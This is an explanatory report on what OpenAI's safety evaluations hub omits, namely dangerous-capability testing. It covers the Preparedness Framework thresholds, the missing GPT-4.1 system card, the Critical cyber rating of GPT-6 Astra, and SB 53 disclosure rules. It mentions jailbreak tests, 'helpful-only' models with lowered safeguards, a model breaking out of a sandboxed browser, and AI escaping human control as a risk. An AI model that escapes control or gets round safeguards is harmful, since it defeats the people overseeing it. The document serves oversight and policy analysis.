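NPR describes the assessors' work as preventing and catching undesirable behaviour by models, and its report doesn't suggest that they will check figures on the hub. Von Arx's criticism is still relevant to the problem of selection. Outsiders can rerun a published test if they have the questions, but they generally need documents or employees who know about a test to learn that OpenAI ran it and never published it. Von Arx similarly told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

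## What the hub leaves out about dangerous capabilities

The hub's largest omission is testing for how much damage a model could help someone do if it complied with a harmful request. OpenAI tests for this capability separately and reports the results elsewhere. The hub's scores describe how a model responds to requests, including harmful ones.

### Refusal tests and capability tests

A refusal test checks whether a model complies with harmful requests. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how good the model is at the harmful task, so a high score is worrying, whereas a high score on a refusal test is reassuring. The tester needs the model to attempt the task, and some testers deliberately lower its safeguards for this reason, as OpenAI (2026) explained in an August post about outside cybersecurity tests. For internal testing, OpenAI also trains "helpful-only" versions of its models,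 which answer even unsafe prompts.

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives both refusal and capability results for one set of questions. The questions, which OpenAI wrote with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The versions meant for launch refused every step of operational planning. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI concluded that they seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five, which could not be seen from the launch versions' refusals.

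As a rough model, the risk from a harmful request has two factors:

expected help to an attacker = chance that the model complies × usefulness of its answer

A refusal test estimates how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not how much its answers could help an attacker. Two models that each comply with 1% of harmful requests would both score 0.99, even if one could only repeat a textbook and the other could plan an attack. This difference in capability matters more when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Capability matters most if someone steals the model and trains the refusals away. The Future of Life Institute gives possible theft as one reason to test more than a model's default behaviour.

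One kind of score can also change without the other. On the harder set of disallowed requests, o1 and o3 both scored 0.92 and o4-mini scored 0.90, so a reader of the hub would have seen almost no change. But OpenAI described o3 and o4-mini as significantly better at hacking than its earlier reasoning models. It tested them on more than 100 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden string. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges and o4-mini solved 41%.

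### What the Preparedness Framework tracks

OpenAI's policy for these capabilities is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers risks of "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Category | High | Critical |
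|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on such targets |
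| AI self-improvement | Speeds up research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good engineering assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership.

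The Preparedness Framework contains the thresholds but no test results for particular models. Those results appear mainly in system cards. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the evaluations themselves, so readers have to turn to the system cards. It calls the evaluations there "a mixed bag".

In the o3 and o4-mini card, OpenAI placed both models below High in all three categories. But it also wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, and that it expected models to cross the High threshold in the near future. In cybersecurity, the models could not complete either of two simulated network attacks until testers gave them part of the solution code.

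The Future of Life Institute counted 7 pages of safety evaluations in this card and 16 pages of evaluations of frontier risks, its term for the most serious dangers from advanced models. The hub draws on only some of the 7 pages of safety evaluations. Page counts are a crude measure, but they show that the hub leaves out most of what OpenAI reported about these models' safety.

### GPT-4.1, a model without a system card

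OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025 and did not publish a system card for it. A spokesperson said this was because it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are "the AI industry's main tool for transparency" and for describing safety tests, but that each company decides whether and when to publish one. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk.

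A month later, Engadget found GPT-4.1 among the models on the hub at launch. This was a gain in transparency, because outsiders could now see the model's scores on the hub's tests and compare them with those of other OpenAI models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI later offered GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to free users as well. The scores therefore mattered to far more people than the developers who first had access.

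But the hub could not settle the disagreement about the missing card, because OpenAI justified not publishing one with a claim about the model's capabilities, and the hub had no tests of dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's position had some basis. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, it published the system card for o3, which it rated below High. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in all three tracked categories, it would have been below High too. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI that GPT-4.1 was weaker, and OpenAI was promoting the model as especially good at programming, a skill relevant to both cybersecurity and AI research.

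### GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 the capabilities that the hub leaves out had become much more serious. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI's first. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

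OpenAI based the rating on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a newer set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI ran at least some of these tests with a level of access that ordinary users do not have.

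Astra also improved at refusing requests, turning down 91.5% in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may come from the choice of prompts, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company designed its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models. According to the card, Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests of handling challenging requests and scored 99.99% on following the instruction hierarchy. A page limited to the hub's kinds of test would therefore have made Astra look like a plain improvement in safety and left out the rating that led OpenAI to delay parts of its development and release.

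There is no evidence that the hub ever showed the rating, but it is unclear what the page contained by then or whether OpenAI was still updating it. *Path to Astra* does not mention the hub and says that further details will appear in the system card.

In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes this as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The same card reports that OpenAI's recent models perform "close to perfectly" on the standard test for disallowed content. Seven months later, the tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub* described the hub as still having the original four groups of tests and no dangerous-capability results. OpenAI had updated the disallowed-content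 tests by then, so it probably chose not to cover dangerous capabilities on the page.

### Whether OpenAI's replies are enough

Someone who reads only a page called "Safety evaluations hub" could reasonably take high scores to mean that a model is safe in general. This concern is an inference from what the page contains, and no named critic appears to have complained that the hub misleads people about dangerous capabilities.

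On the hub itself, OpenAI tells readers to consult the system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments alongside the scores. This is a good answer to anyone who accuses the company of hiding the results. It is less helpful to readers who stop at the hub, because they will not learn there that a particular model has a High or Critical rating. The advice was of little use for GPT-4.1, which had no system card.

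A second defence is that details of dangerous-capability tests could help attackers. The Future of Life Institute notes that companies may cite such "infohazard" concerns to limit transparency, especially in biosecurity. The concern is legitimate for test questions, laboratory procedures and unfixed flaws, but it does not justify leaving the ratings out of the hub, since OpenAI already publishes them. In *Path to Astra*, the company described what the model had achieved without giving attackers the technical details, while it was still reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers.

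A better reason to keep raw capability scores off the hub is that they are easy to misread. OpenAI treats them as lower bounds, because better tools or more attempts might bring out abilities that its tests missed. Scores can also be too high if a model has already seen the answers, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. Scores from a model tested without its safeguards exaggerate what an ordinary user could get from the product.

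OpenAI could avoid most of these problems by listing each model's Preparedness rating in every category beside its name, with a link to the evidence. It could mark models it had not assessed as "not assessed" and give the reason. This would take little space and disclose nothing dangerous. According to Wiggers, OpenAI said at launch that it might add more evaluations over time, so the change would fit its plans. Until OpenAI makes it, the complaint remains valid, though it concerns how OpenAI presents its results more than secrecy.

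### What California's law requires

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, no law required it to publish a safety report. California has since passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

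The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it: more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company can no longer avoid a report simply by saying that a model is not at the frontier. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a transparency report no later than the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise:

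- the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- other steps the company took to follow its own published safety framework.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, so a Preparedness rating may not cover every risk the law does. Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they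 removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The hub as OpenAI launched it would not satisfy these requirements, because it has no assessments of catastrophic risk. Its format is less of an obstacle, since the law lets a company put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, and nothing in the text seems to rule out a web page. OpenAI would have to add summaries of such assessments and basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. It would also have to publish all of this by the day it releases the model, rather than only updating the page "periodically."

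OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets such laws. In it, the company commits to recording the results in a report on each covered model and to publishing details in system cards or other reporting when the model launches. The section on model reporting does not mention the hub.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". SB 53 is limited even as a transparency measure, because it requires companies to summarize the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks but does not prescribe particular tests. OpenAI must now disclose more about catastrophic risk than it published on the hub, but it still largely decides how to measure that risk.
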